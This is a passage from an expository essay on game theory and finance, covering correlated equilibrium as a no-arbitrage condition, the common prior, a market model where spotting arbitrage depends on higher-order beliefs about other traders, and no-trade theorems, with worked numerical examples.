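where *uᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff and the sum runs over the other players' actions *s*. The term in square brackets is what player *i*'s side bet pays for choosing *j* over *k*. A correlated equilibrium is therefore a distribution under which none of the side bets has a negative expected value.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses a variant of Farkas' lemma. Arrange all the side bets in a table with one row for each bet and one column for each outcome, as in the example above, and pick any outcome. Then exactly one of the following is true:

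- the outsider can take nonnegative multiples of the bets that never lose in any outcome and win in the chosen one; or
- some probability distribution gives the chosen outcome a positive probability and gives every bet an expected value of at least zero.

The distribution in the second case is a correlated equilibrium, which proves the theorem. In the example, Row's bet on Down has a nonnegative expected value only if Down has probability zero. Column's bet on Right then loses 1 whenever Column plays Right, so Right must also have probability zero, and all the probability falls on (Up, Left).

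The probabilities of the outcomes serve the same purpose as the state prices in the market for the bond and the stock, except that here the players choose which state occurs. The outsider may win nothing, and whether the players lose money depends on what they do.

Nau and McCardle show that no game lets the outsider win whatever the players do. If each outcome had its own arbitrage, the outsider could add them together and win everywhere, so it is enough to show that no set of bets wins in every outcome. The outsider's stake on "*j* over *k*" can be read as advice to move some probability from *j* to *k*. A player who keeps following this advice eventually reaches a mixture of actions in which as much probability flows into each action as flows out. With that mixture, the player's side bets have an expected value of zero, whatever the others do. If every player uses such a mixture, the outsider's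 expected winnings are zero, so the outsider cannot win in every outcome.

It follows that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium. Proofs that Nash equilibria exist usually need a more advanced tool, a fixed-point theorem.

### Aumann's route and two optimists

Aumann had derived correlated equilibrium three years earlier in a different way. In his model, a state also specifies which action each player takes, and each player knows their own action. He proves that if the players have a common prior, and each player maximizes their expected payoff given what they know in every state, then the probabilities of the outcomes form a correlated equilibrium.

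The proof starts with a player who takes the same action in several information cells. If the action is best in each of those cells, it is also best on average across them, so it is best for a player who knows only that a mediator has recommended it. Because all the players average using the same prior, one distribution satisfies the conditions for all of them.

Without a common prior, each player has their own distribution, and the conclusion becomes much weaker. Aumann shows this with a two-player zero-sum game. The table gives Row's payoffs.

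| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), where Row wins 1 from Column. But suppose Row gives a probability of 1/3 each to (Middle, Centre) and (Bottom, Right), and 1/6 each to (Middle, Right) and (Bottom, Centre). Column gives 1/6 to each of the first two and 1/3 to each of the last two. Row then expects to win 9 with probability 2/3 and lose 9 with probability 1/3, which is 3 on average, and Column expects the same. Row would expect only 2 from switching to Top, and Column only 2 from switching to Left, so both are acting rationally on their beliefs.

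No action is strictly dominated, so eliminating strictly dominated actions removes nothing. Row might play Middle expecting Centre, and Column might play Centre expecting Bottom. Row might play Bottom expecting Right, and Column might play Right expecting Middle. In this cycle at least one player is always wrong about the other, but every choice is a best reply to some belief. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, showed that common knowledge of the players' rationality, without a common prior, rules out nothing beyond what this elimination removes.

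An outsider who can bet with both players does better than someone who only reasons about them. Suppose the outsider takes, once each, Row's bets for choosing Middle or Bottom over Top, and Column's bets for choosing Centre or Right over Left. At (Middle, Centre), Row wins 7 from the outsider, the difference between the 9 Row earned and the 2 that Top would have earned. Column pays the outsider 11, because Column lost 9 and would have gained 2 by playing Left. The outsider is left with 4, and also wins 4 at each of the other three outcomes that the players think possible. The outsider wins 1 if Row plays Top and Column doesn't play Left, 3 if Column plays Left and Row doesn't play Top, and nothing at (Top, Left).

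Each player is willing to accept these bets, but together the bets guarantee the outsider a profit. Nau and McCardle work through another game with the same kind of cycle and conclude that players must avoid betting on each other's mistakes and must also avoid betting that they can all outguess one another. In terms of beliefs, the second requirement amounts to a common prior.

### Does no-arbitrage replace the common prior?

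Nau and McCardle derive the common prior that Aumann has to assume. They require that the group not lose money to an outsider, and show that the players must then act as if they had a common prior over the outcomes of the game. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau, 1992) extended the approach to games in which players also have Harsanyi's types.

One advantage of Nau and McCardle's approach is that an outsider can observe which bets people accept, but not a prior. The approach also doesn't require imagining an earlier stage at which the players had the same information. Aumann's players need exact probabilities for every state, while Nau and McCardle's don't need precise beliefs or agreement on a particular correlated equilibrium, as long as the outcome they reach has positive probability in one.

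However, this requirement is harder to justify than de Finetti's. A person who accepts bets that add up to a certain loss has made a mistake by their own standards, because they bear the whole loss. Row and Column bear their losses separately. In Aumann's game, each expects to gain from their own side bets, and neither has a reason to care that the total is negative. So anyone who thinks rational people can have different priors will also think that rational people can, as a group, lose money to an outsider. Nau and McCardle have shown that two assumptions have the same consequences, but they have not derived a common prior from the rationality of individuals. Morris remarked that their result came close to his own theorem on common priors, which concerns bets between traders.

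Competition might justify the requirement. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, argue that people come to appear rational by adapting to markets in which arbitrageurs exploit anyone who is inconsistent. This is plausible where the same people bet repeatedly against well-funded opponents. It is less plausible for a game that people play once, and the Palm episode shows that arbitrageurs can fail to remove an obvious inconsistency even on a stock exchange.

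Most games have no outsider to bet with. Nau and McCardle accept this, but reply that game theorists already assume that the players' exact payoffs are common knowledge. If the players cannot even imagine a market in which they could back those payoffs with money, it is hard to see how they came to know them. This is a good reply to conventional game theory, but it makes the betting market only as plausible as the common-knowledge assumption it replaces, and many real players know each other's payoffs only roughly.

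### When money is worth more after a loss

The bets reveal less if the players are risk-averse. A risk-averse person values an extra dollar more after a loss than after a win, so their willingness to bet on an outcome depends on both how likely they think it is and how much they would value extra money if it happened. Their bets therefore reveal what economists call risk-neutral probabilities, which are the person's probabilities for each outcome multiplied by the value to them of an extra dollar in that outcome, then rescaled to add up to one.

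Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, works this out for matching pennies, in which Row wins a dollar from Column if their coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. He assumes both players are risk averse enough that an extra dollar is worth exactly twice as much to them after losing as after winning. Suppose both believe that a match has probability one half. Each player's risk-neutral probabilities then put twice as much weight on losing as on winning, so the risk-neutral probability of a match is 1/3 for Row and 2/3 for Column.

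Two players with identical beliefs therefore bet as if they disagreed, and an outsider can profit. Row would pay up to two thirds of a cent for a ticket that pays one cent if the coins differ. Column would pay the same for a ticket that pays one cent if they match. The outsider can sell each player their preferred ticket for 0.6 cents, collecting 1.2 cents and paying out one cent whatever happens. The players would do better to bet with each other. Nau points out that if Column agrees to pay Row a dollar when the coins differ, and Row agrees to pay Column a dollar when they match, the bet cancels out the game's payoffs.

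Risk aversion also makes the side bets implied by the players' choices less informative. If both players are risk-neutral, the only correlated equilibrium of matching pennies gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4. With Nau's risk-averse players, choosing Heads over Tails shows only that Row would accept a bet that wins 1 if Column plays Heads and loses 1/2 if Column plays Tails. Bets this cautious allow many more distributions, with the risk-neutral probability of a match anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. Nau proves the general result that risk aversion never removes an equilibrium and may add others.

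The players can also disagree without giving the outsider an arbitrage. Suppose that Row and Column are each two-thirds confident of winning. Row's weights on a match (2/3 × 1) and a mismatch (1/3 × 2) are then equal, and so are Column's. Both players now have risk-neutral probabilities of one half, so the outsider cannot profit by selling them tickets or find an arbitrage in their choices in the game. Yet their beliefs contradict each other, and each expects to win 33 cents on average.

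Nau's *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* applies the common prior assumption to risk-neutral probabilities, which combine a player's beliefs with their need for money in each outcome, and allows the players' actual beliefs to differ. Nau and McCardle had already argued that risk-neutral probabilities are all that anyone can observe in a market, and all that matters for predicting how people trade. These probabilities may be enough to decide which bets are safe, but an outsider who knows only the bets cannot tell whether the players share a prior without also knowing how much a dollar is worth to each of them in every outcome.

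## A market where a certain gain depends on how far other traders reason

Nau and McCardle's outsider could take the same bet four times without changing its terms. A trader in a market often cannot, because her orders move the price, as do everyone else's. So whether another order would certainly have earned her more depends on what the others ordered or, if she cannot see their orders, on what she can work out about how they think. Bhattacharya asks when a trader has to reason this way to recognise an arbitrage.

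### From the price to the other traders' orders

In Bhattacharya's model, all traders know the probabilities of the asset's payoffs and the rule that turns their orders into a price. They do not know one another's strategies, so each trader has a belief hierarchy about those strategies.

Each trader places an order, and the rule produces a price. A trader's inferred set contains the strategies of the others that, combined with her own, could have led to that price. She has an arbitrage if a single alternative strategy would have done better than her own against everything in the set. Bhattacharya's first theorem is that an arbitrage exists exactly when some trader's strategy is dominated given that trader's inferred set. The strategy may have been sensible when she chose it and become dominated only because the price rules out the cases in which it would have done well.

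This example has simpler pricing than Bhattacharya's because cash earns no interest. An asset pays 10 for certain. Ann and Bob each order between 0 and 5 units, and the unit price is twice the total number ordered. If Ann orders 3 and Bob orders 1, the price is 8 and Ann earns 3 × (10 − 8) = 6. The table gives Ann's earnings for every pair of orders. Bob's earnings follow the same pattern.

| Ann orders | Bob orders 0 | Bob orders 1 | Bob orders 2 | Bob orders 3 | Bob orders 4 | Bob orders 5 |
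|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 0 | −6 | −12 | −18 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −16 | −24 | −32 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −30 | −40 | −50 |

If traders could buy any quantity at the posted price, every price below 10 would offer an arbitrage. Here, larger orders raise the price. Suppose Ann and Bob order 2 units each, so that the price is 8. If Ann had ordered a third unit, the price would have been 10 and she would have earned nothing on any of the three. Both traders can see that the asset costs 2 less than it will certainly pay, but neither can gain by ordering more.

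Now suppose Ann ordered 3 units and the price is 8. Total orders must be 4, so Bob ordered 1. Ann earns 6, and she would have earned 8 by ordering 2 units. She would have given up a profit of 2 on the third unit but saved 2 on each of the others. Her order is dominated given her inference that Bob ordered 1 unit, and she can see this without any opinion about his reasoning.

Whether Ann can collect the extra 2 depends on timing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes the stage when players have decided but do not know one another's choices from the stage when all choices are public and final. If the exchange announces a provisional price and lets Ann amend her order while Bob's stands, she can collect the 2. If the trade has settled, she cannot, and the 2 only measures her regret. Selling the third unit back would not help, because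 even if she recovered the price she paid, her remaining 2 units would earn 4 in total.

### Rounds of elimination

Before she sees any price, Ann can still narrow down what Bob might do. Her expected earnings depend only on how many units she expects him to order on average. Ordering 3 is best only if she is sure that he will order nothing, and then 2 is equally good. Ordering 2 is best if she expects him to order 2 or fewer, ordering 1 if she expects between 2 and 4, and staying out if she expects 4 or more. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* calls an action justifiable if it is optimal under some belief about the other player. Orders of 4 and 5 are not justifiable, because no belief makes either of them best.

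These facts start a process of elimination in which each round uses beliefs one level higher than the last.

- Ann will not order 4 or 5, because 3 earns more whatever Bob does. Bob will not either, for the same reason. To reach this conclusion about her own order, Ann needs no beliefs about Bob.
- If Ann is sure that Bob avoids 4 and 5, she will not stay out, because ordering 1 unit earns at least 2 against any order from 0 to 3. The possible orders are now 1, 2 and 3.
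- If Ann is also sure that Bob has reached this conclusion about himself, she knows that he will order at least 1. Ordering 3 then always earns less than ordering 2. To get this far, she must believe that Bob believes that she avoids strictly dominated orders.

The process stops with 1 and 2 remaining. Ordering 2 earns more than ordering 1 if Bob orders 1, but they earn the same if he orders 2, so neither strictly dominates the other.

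Unlike Nau and McCardle's outsider, Ann may need to know how many of these rounds Bob has worked through, because her gain may depend on it.

### When Ann cannot tell exactly what Bob ordered

Suppose the exchange publishes prices only in bands, and Ann, who ordered 3 units, learns that the price was either 6 or 8. Bob must have ordered 0 or 1. If he ordered 1, she earned 6 and would have earned 8 by ordering 2. If he ordered 0, she earned 12 and would have earned the same by ordering 2. Ordering 2 could not have hurt her and might have helped, as with buying the stock priced at 0.5 in the first market. But Bhattacharya's arbitrage requires an alternative that does better against everything in the inferred set, and ordering 2 does no better if Bob ordered 0.

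Ann may be able to work out Bob's order by thinking about his beliefs. Staying out makes sense for him only if he expects her to order 4 or more units on average, and orders of 4 and 5 are strictly dominated. If Ann is sure that Bob orders sensibly and that he expects her to do the same, she can conclude that he ordered 1 unit, which makes the gain of 2 certain. If she suspects that he expected her to order recklessly, the gain is not certain. The two cases differ only in her belief about his belief about her, since the orders, the price band and the asset's payoff are the same in both.

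If Ann's order of 3 was optimal given her beliefs, she must have first been certain that Bob would order nothing, and therefore that he expected a large order from her. She can see the certain gain only if she abandons that view. This illustrates Bhattacharya's main conclusion, that an arbitrage arises only when a trader updates her beliefs about other traders' strategies and beliefs.

Suppose a trader in the example chose the best order given her beliefs, but one alternative would have done better in every case that the price leaves possible. She must have given some probability to a case that the price excludes, because otherwise the alternative would have had higher expected earnings when she placed her order. She therefore has to revise her beliefs when she sees the price. This argument does not cover a trader who orders 4 units, because she could have done better with 3 whatever she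 believed.

### Prices that reveal nothing and prices that reveal everything

How much a trader has to think about the others depends on how much she can infer from the price. If she can infer nothing about their orders, her inferred set contains everything they could do, and she can shrink it only by reasoning about their reasoning. When she can work out their exact orders, the orders form a Nash equilibrium if and only if no trader has a certain gain.

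The table counts the pairs of orders, out of the 36 possible, that leave neither Ann nor Bob with a certain gain.

| What they infer from the price | What they believe about each other | Orders that leave no certain gain | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 0, 1, 2 or 3 each | 16 |
| nothing | each is sure that the other avoids strictly dominated orders | 1, 2 or 3 each | 9 |
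| nothing | each is also sure that the other is sure of this | 1 or 2 each | 4 |
| the other's exact order | anything | one orders 2, the other orders 1 or 2 | 3 |

Reasoning shortens the list, but an exact price shortens it further, even if neither trader reasons about the other's reasoning. Only the exact price excludes the pair in which Ann and Bob order 1 unit each. They then earn 12 between them, the same as at the two remaining pairs in which one orders 2 and the other 1, and more than at the third. But each could have earned 8 instead of 6 by ordering 2 if the other still ordered 1.

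The pattern agrees with earlier work on games. In *Rationalizable Conjectural Equilibrium*, Rubinstein and Wolinsky study players who see only an imperfect signal of what the others have done. They start from the point that a steady state must be a Nash equilibrium only if people observe one another's actions perfectly. Their solution lies between Nash equilibrium and rationalizability, which in two-player games is what survives repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* also supports the idea that mutual reasoning matters less once players know enough about each other. It proves, without assuming common knowledge, that if two players know the game, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures about what they will do, those conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

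Higher-order beliefs therefore matter most between the extremes, as with the price band. Adding traders does not by itself create such a case here. If ten traders placed orders and the exact price were public, Ann could infer only the total that the other nine had ordered, but she would need only that total to work out whether a different order would have earned her more. She would have to think about the other traders if the price also reflected random orders, or if it reached traders late or rounded.

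### Adjusting to prices instead of reasoning

Bhattacharya also claims that a price that adjusts step by step can imitate higher-order reasoning. Suppose Ann and Bob trade repeatedly, with a new asset each time, and neither thinks about the other's thinking. After each round, each infers from the price what the other ordered and, if a different order would have been better, places that order next time. If both start by ordering 5 units, and choose 3 when 2 and 3 would do equally well, they trade as follows.

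| Round | Each orders | Price | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | −50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | −6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

After round 5, neither trader wants to change their order. Each adjustment has the same effect as a round of elimination. After one adjustment, every order is a best reply to some possible order, so nobody orders 4 or 5. After two, every order is a best reply to an order from 0 to 3, so nobody orders 0. After three, nobody orders 3. A fourth adjustment is enough to reach a Nash equilibrium from any starting point, if traders keep an order that is already a best reply.

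*Best response adaptation under dominance solvability* (Kukushkin, 2007) proves more generally that if repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies leaves a single outcome in a game with finitely many strategies, then players who all switch to their best replies at the same time reach a Nash equilibrium in finitely many steps. Ann and Bob's market does not quite meet this condition, because elimination leaves each of them two orders, but the steps above show convergence directly.

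With a third trader, Cara, who can also order up to 5 units, elimination still removes orders of 4 and 5 but then stops. Ann might sensibly stay out if she expects Bob and Cara to order 4 units between them, or order 3 if she expects both to stay out. Adjustment can also fail. If all three begin with 3 units, the price is 18 and each loses 24. In the next round all three stay out, and the price is 0. If they return to 3 units each time this happens, the price alternates between 18 and 0 for as long as they trade.

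This joint failure is typical of a large class of markets. The asset's profit margin falls as total orders rise, just as a firm's margin falls as total output rises in a Cournot market, where competing firms choose quantities and the price depends on total output. *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Models* (1995) compares elimination in such markets with cobweb dynamics, in which producers repeatedly choose output in response to the last price. When there are enough firms and customers, elimination leads to a single outcome if and only if the cobweb process converges to the competitive equilibrium from every starting point.

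Even then, adjusting costs Ann and Bob money. They lose 50 each in the first round and 6 in the third, while two traders who reasoned from the start would lose nothing. Adjusting is also less robust, because each trader expects the other to repeat the last order, and in this example they are wrong until the end. If Ann reasoned one step further, she would know after the first round that Bob was about to stay out, and she could order 2 units and earn 12.

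### Where the argument needs repair

The first theorem depends on Bhattacharya's definition of a dominated response, under which the better strategy may vary with what the others do. An arbitrage requires one strategy that is better in every case the trader thinks possible. This is why the bond buyer in the first market had no arbitrage, even though the buyer would have regretted the purchase in either state.

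The same can happen to Ann. Suppose she orders 1 unit and can infer only that Bob ordered either 0 or 5. She earns 8 if he ordered 0 and loses 2 if he ordered 5. In each case another order would have been better. If Bob ordered 0, she could have earned 12 by ordering 2, and if he ordered 5, she could have avoided the loss by staying out. Her order therefore counts as a dominated response. Yet no certain gain exists, because no single order beats 1 unit in both cases. Ordering 2 loses 8 if Bob ordered 5, and staying out earns nothing if he ordered 0. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, 1 unit is her best order, with expected earnings of 3.

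The problem disappears when the price reveals the others' orders exactly, because only one case remains. It also disappears if the definition requires a single strategy that is better across the whole inferred set. But then the theorem becomes almost trivial, because "dominated given the set" and "there is an arbitrage given the set" describe the same better strategy. The substance of the theory would then lie in how traders arrive at their inferred sets and how much their reasoning adds.

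The proof of the theorem has a separate gap, because it overlooks sets of strategies that overlap without either containing the other. Such overlaps are common in Ann and Bob's market. Suppose Ann expects Bob to order 1, 2 or 3, thinks 1 more likely than 3, and therefore orders 2. If the published price band is 10 to 12, Bob ordered 3 or 4, and she would have done better in both cases with 1 unit. If the band is 4 to 6, he ordered 0 or 1, and no other order would have earned her more in either case. Both inferred sets partly overlap the set she expected, but only the first gives her a certain gain, so a proof has to examine the earnings in such cases.

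The example contradicts both directions of a later theorem that links arbitrage to the orders that survive elimination. Orders of 1 unit each survive every round, but if the price is exact, each trader can see that 2 units would certainly have earned more. An order of 3 does not survive, but if Ann can infer only that Bob ordered 0 or 1, she has no certain gain. To judge an arbitrage, one has to combine what traders can conclude by elimination before they see a price with the inferred set, which is what they can conclude from the price.

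Esponda (2013), in *Rationalizable conjectural equilibrium*, developed a solution concept that combines what players learn from feedback with what they learn from introspection. Applied to this market, it gives the right answer in both problem cases. With an exact price, it excludes orders of 1 unit each, because neither is a best reply to what the traders can see. With the price band, it excludes Ann's order of 3, because that order makes sense only if Bob stayed out, and it would make sense for Bob to stay out only if he expected an order that Ann would never place.

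The theorem also cannot be used to tell which trader reasoned badly. Suppose Ann orders 3 and Bob orders 4, at a price of 14. Ann's order made sense if she was sure that Bob would stay out, while Bob's made no sense, whatever he expected. Yet Ann, like Bob, has a certain gain from changing her order, because she loses 12 and would have lost nothing by staying out.

Another difficulty is that Bhattacharya's proof of the paper's first proposition lets a trader undo an order at the price she paid. This is reasonable for someone too small to move the market, but in the model, traders' orders do affect the price. Suppose Ann pays 14 for each of her 3 units and then tries to sell them. If the pricing rule applied to what was left, only Bob's 4 units would count and the price would be 8. She would lose 18, instead of the 12 she loses by keeping the units until they pay 10.

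The paper's main idea holds despite these faults in its definitions and proofs. As the price band shows, a trader who cannot see the others' orders may need beliefs about their beliefs to tell whether a gain is certain. But the theorems are not reliable as stated, and the economics catalogues list no revision of Bhattacharya's paper since it appeared in November 2022.

### Measuring how far traders reason

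Bhattacharya also proposes ways to measure how many orders of belief the traders in a market use. The number matters in practice because, according to Purdue University's *Who is on the other side of your trade*, households as a group misjudge how other investors will behave and lose money on short-run trades based on those beliefs.

In Ann and Bob's market, an order placed before any price appears gives only an upper limit on how far the trader has reasoned. A trader who orders 4 or 5 has placed a strictly dominated order. One who stays out is not sure that the other trader avoids strictly dominated orders. One who orders 3 has completed at most two rounds of elimination. But a trader who orders 1 or 2 may have worked through every round, or may have guessed that the other would order about 2. Watching a market settle down doesn't help much either, because traders who only react to past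 prices end up with the same orders as traders who reason. An observer would learn more from orders that traders could amend after seeing a price band, such as Ann's choice between keeping 3 units and switching to 2. Even then, a cautious trader might switch only because she could not lose by it.

### What the traders must agree on

The model requires all traders to use the same payoff probabilities and to know that they do, though their other beliefs may differ. In the example, both traders know that the asset pays 10. Suppose instead that Bob thinks it will pay 6. He would then do well to stay out if he expected Ann to order 2 or more, which is a sensible expectation. If Ann considers this possible, then after ordering 3 units and seeing the price band of 6 to 8, she can no longer rule out that he stayed out. Her gain of 2 is no longer certain, even though Bob reasons as well as before.

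They must also know the pricing rule. If Ann wrongly thought that the price equalled total orders, she would conclude from a price of 8 that Bob had ordered 5 units. She would then calculate that ordering 2 units would have earned her 6, the same as her 3 units did, and would miss the real gain. *Partial Equilibrium Thinking in General Equilibrium* (Bastianello and Fontanier, 2021) models traders who make a related mistake. They learn from prices without understanding how everyone's responses produce those prices, and the feedback between prices and beliefs can then lead prices arbitrarily far from what assets are worth.

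The traders need not share beliefs about one another's orders. Ann may be certain that Bob will stay out, while Bob is certain that Ann will. Both then order 3, the price is 12 and each loses 6. No common prior could give this outcome a positive probability, because Ann would then have some doubt that Bob would stay out. The common prior in Aumann's theorem prevents such mistakes, whereas Bhattacharya's model allows them, although each trader can infer from the exact price of 12 that the other ordered 3 and that ordering a single unit would have earned 2.

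## Two traders with the same prior and different news

A common prior would have ruled out Ann and Bob's mistake, but traders who share one can still disagree about an asset's value if they have heard different news. This disagreement stops being a reason to trade once each trader considers why the other is willing to trade.

Suppose five states are equally likely. Trader 1 learns only whether the state is one of 1, 2 and 3 or one of 4 and 5, and trader 2 learns only whether it is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3, 4 and 5, as in Hellman and Pintér's example. An asset pays 1 in states 1 and 4 and nothing in the others. Before any news it is worth 0.4, which is also its price. Both traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about expected gains.

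| State | Asset pays | Trader 1 values it at | Trader 2 values it at | Trade that looks good to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | trader 1 sells to trader 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | trader 1 sells to trader 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | none, since both want to sell |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | trader 2 sells to trader 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | trader 2 sells to trader 1 |

If the true state is 1, trader 1 expects to gain 1/15 by selling a unit at 0.4, and trader 2 expects to gain 1/10 by buying it. But trader 2 wants to buy only in states 1 and 2, so trader 1 can rule out state 3 when trader 2 accepts. The asset pays in one of the two remaining states, so trader 1 now values it at 1/2 and no longer wants to sell at 0.4. Trader 1's earlier value of 1/3 included state 3, where the asset is worthless and selling it would have gained the full 0.4, but trader 2 refuses to buy in that state.

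Trader 1 should not sell even if both traders must submit binding orders at the same time, without trader 1 seeing the acceptance first. The order to sell would lose 0.6 in state 1, gain 0.4 in state 2 and have no effect in state 3, an average loss of 1/15.

The opposite trade fails in the same way. In state 4 or 5, trader 1 wants to buy at 0.4 and trader 2 wants to sell. But trader 1 buys only in those two states, so if trader 1 accepts, trader 2 learns that the state is not 3. Trader 2 also revises its estimate to 1/2 and withdraws.

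No other price lets both traders expect to gain. Trader 1 never gains by selling at 1/3 or less, and trader 2 never buys above 1/2. At any price between 1/3 and 1/2, trader 2 buys only in states 1 and 2, where the asset is worth 1/2 and trader 1 would lose by selling. At exactly 1/2, a sale is possible in those two states, but neither trader expects to gain from it.

### Why the traders cannot agree to disagree

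Aumann proved the theorem behind this example in 1976. If two people have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that one gives an event probability *a* and the other gives it probability *b*, then *a* = *b*. Aumann defined common knowledge to prove this, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the first mathematical analysis of the idea to a 1967 report by Morris Friedell.

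The proof has four steps.

1. Let *C* be the set of states that the earlier test for common knowledge reaches from the true state. Anything that is common knowledge is true throughout *C*.
2. *C* is made up of whole information cells of the first person, who gives the event probability *a* in each of them.
3. The probability of the event given *C* is a weighted average of its probabilities in those cells. They all equal *a*, so the average is *a* too.
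4. *C* is also made up of whole cells of the second person, so the same probability equals *b*.

The common prior matters in the last step, because without it the two averages would use different weights.

In the five-state example, *C* contains all five states. Each trader's value depends on the state, so the values are not common knowledge and can differ. Only their averages must match. Trader 1's average is 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.4, and trader 2's is 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.4. After trader 2 publicly accepts in state 1, *C* shrinks to states 1 and 2, and both traders value the asset at 1/2.

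If the number of states is finite, people who keep telling each other their probabilities always reach agreement. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who both give a proposition a probability of 3/4, run different experiments, and then exchange their estimates. The estimates start at 12/14 and 15/21, move to 7/9 and 15/17, and settle at 7/9 for both. The proposition is false in this example, so the estimate they agree on is worse than the one they held before the experiments.

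Two traders with a common prior can have common knowledge that their expectations differ, but not of whose is higher. Suppose an asset is equally likely to pay 1 or 3, and it is common knowledge that trader 2 has learned the payoff and trader 1 has not. Then it is common knowledge that trader 1 expects 2 and that trader 2 expects either 1 or 3, but not that trader 2 expects more than trader 1. They can't agree to trade on this difference, because agreeing on who buys and who sells would make its direction common knowledge.

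### Bets between risk-neutral traders

In 1983 Sebenius and Geanakoplos applied this reasoning to bets. If two risk-neutral traders have a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet between them.

To see why, let *f* be the amount that trader 1 pays trader 2 in each state, negative when trader 2 pays. If it were common knowledge that both expected to gain, trader 2 would expect a positive *f* in each of their cells within *C*, so the average of *f* over *C* would be positive. Trader 1 would expect a negative *f* in each of their own cells within *C*, so the average would be negative. With a common prior, these are the same average, so it would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. Aumann's theorem requires each person's exact probability to be common knowledge, whereas this argument requires only the sign of each trader's expected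 gain to be.

In the five-state example, the traders' willingness to trade is far from common knowledge, since in state 1 trader 1 does not even know that trader 2 wants to buy. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) constructed a harder case, in which each trader is certain that the other is willing to trade.

In their example, trader 1 wins a dollar from trader 2 if the answer to a question is yes, and loses a dollar if it is no. The answer is related to a signal from 1 to 5, with the following probabilities.

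| Signal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Trader 1 learns whether the signal is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Trader 2 learns whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. If the signal is 3, trader 1 gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 and trader 2 gives "no" a probability of 2/3, so both want to bet. Trader 1 works out that trader 2 would also want to bet if the signal were 4, because trader 2 would then give "no" a probability of 5/9. Trader 1 therefore seems to learn nothing from trader 2's acceptance. Trader 2 can reason the same way about trader 1.

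But each trader should also consider when the other would accept the bet. At signal 1, trader 2 knows the signal and refuses, because "yes" has a probability of 0.8. A trader 1 who sees {1, 2} can therefore get a bet only at signal 2, where "no" has a probability of 3/4, and should refuse too. Similarly, trader 1 refuses at signal 5, so a trader 2 who sees {4, 5} can get a bet only at signal 4, where "yes" has a probability of 3/4, and should also refuse. At signal 3, trader 1 now knows that trader 2 would refuse at signal 4, so if trader 2 accepts, the signal must be 3, where the two answers are equally likely. Neither trader expects to gain, so neither will bet if both are even slightly risk-averse.

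### Risk-averse traders

Risk-averse people may trade for reasons unrelated to news, for example to insure themselves. Milgrom and Stokey exclude these reasons by assuming, as one of their theorem's four conditions, that the traders have already made all such trades before the news arrives.

- No trader likes risk.
- The initial allocation is efficient. Before the news, no contract that depends only on payoff-relevant events, meaning those that affect people's wealth or tastes, could make one trader better off and nobody worse off.
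- Beliefs are concordant, which means that all traders agree on how likely each signal is given each payoff-relevant event. They may disagree about how likely the events are.
- It is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone likes it at least as much as not trading.

Under these conditions every trader is indifferent between the proposed trade and no trade. If they are all strictly risk-averse, the only trade that meets the conditions is no trade.

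The proof turns a trade made after the news into a contract signed before it. Suppose that after the news one trader strictly preferred the trade. The traders could have signed a contract beforehand to make this trade if the state was in *C* and to do nothing otherwise. Because *C* is made up of whole cells for every trader, each would have expected to do at least as well with the contract as without it, and one would have expected to do better.

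This does not yet contradict efficiency, because whether the state is in *C* may depend on the signals, while efficiency excludes only contracts that depend on payoff-relevant events. The traders can remove this dependence by replacing the trades, for each payoff-relevant event, with their average over the signals. Averaging eliminates side bets on the signals, which leaves no risk-averse trader worse off. Because beliefs are concordant, all the traders calculate the same averages, so purchases still equal sales. The averaged contract would therefore improve on the initial allocation, which contradicts its efficiency. Strictly risk-averse traders also cannot all be indifferent between no trade and some other trade, because half of the averaged contract would then be a strict improvement.

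Concordance is weaker than a common prior. Suppose an optimist gives a product a 0.6 chance of selling and a pessimist gives it 0.4. Both are risk-averse, with logarithmic utility, and each has a wealth of 1 whether the product sells or flops. Before any news, they trade a claim that pays 1 if the product sells, at a price of 0.5. The optimist ends up with 1.2 if it sells and 0.8 if it flops, and the pessimist has the reverse. Then they read a report that both consider three times as likely if the product will sell as if it will flop. The optimist's probability rises to 9/11 and the pessimist's to 2/3. They still disagree, but the price of the claim rises to 0.75, and at that price neither wants to trade again.

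### What price changes reveal

In this example, the odds of a sale implied by the price rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and this threefold increase exactly matches the strength of the report. Milgrom and Stokey prove that under their conditions the change in relative prices depends only on the news, not on the traders' tastes, wealth or prior beliefs. If only the optimist had read the report, the pessimist could have worked out its strength from the price change without knowing anything about the optimist. The level of a price is harder to interpret, because a high price may reflect good news, rich buyers or optimism.

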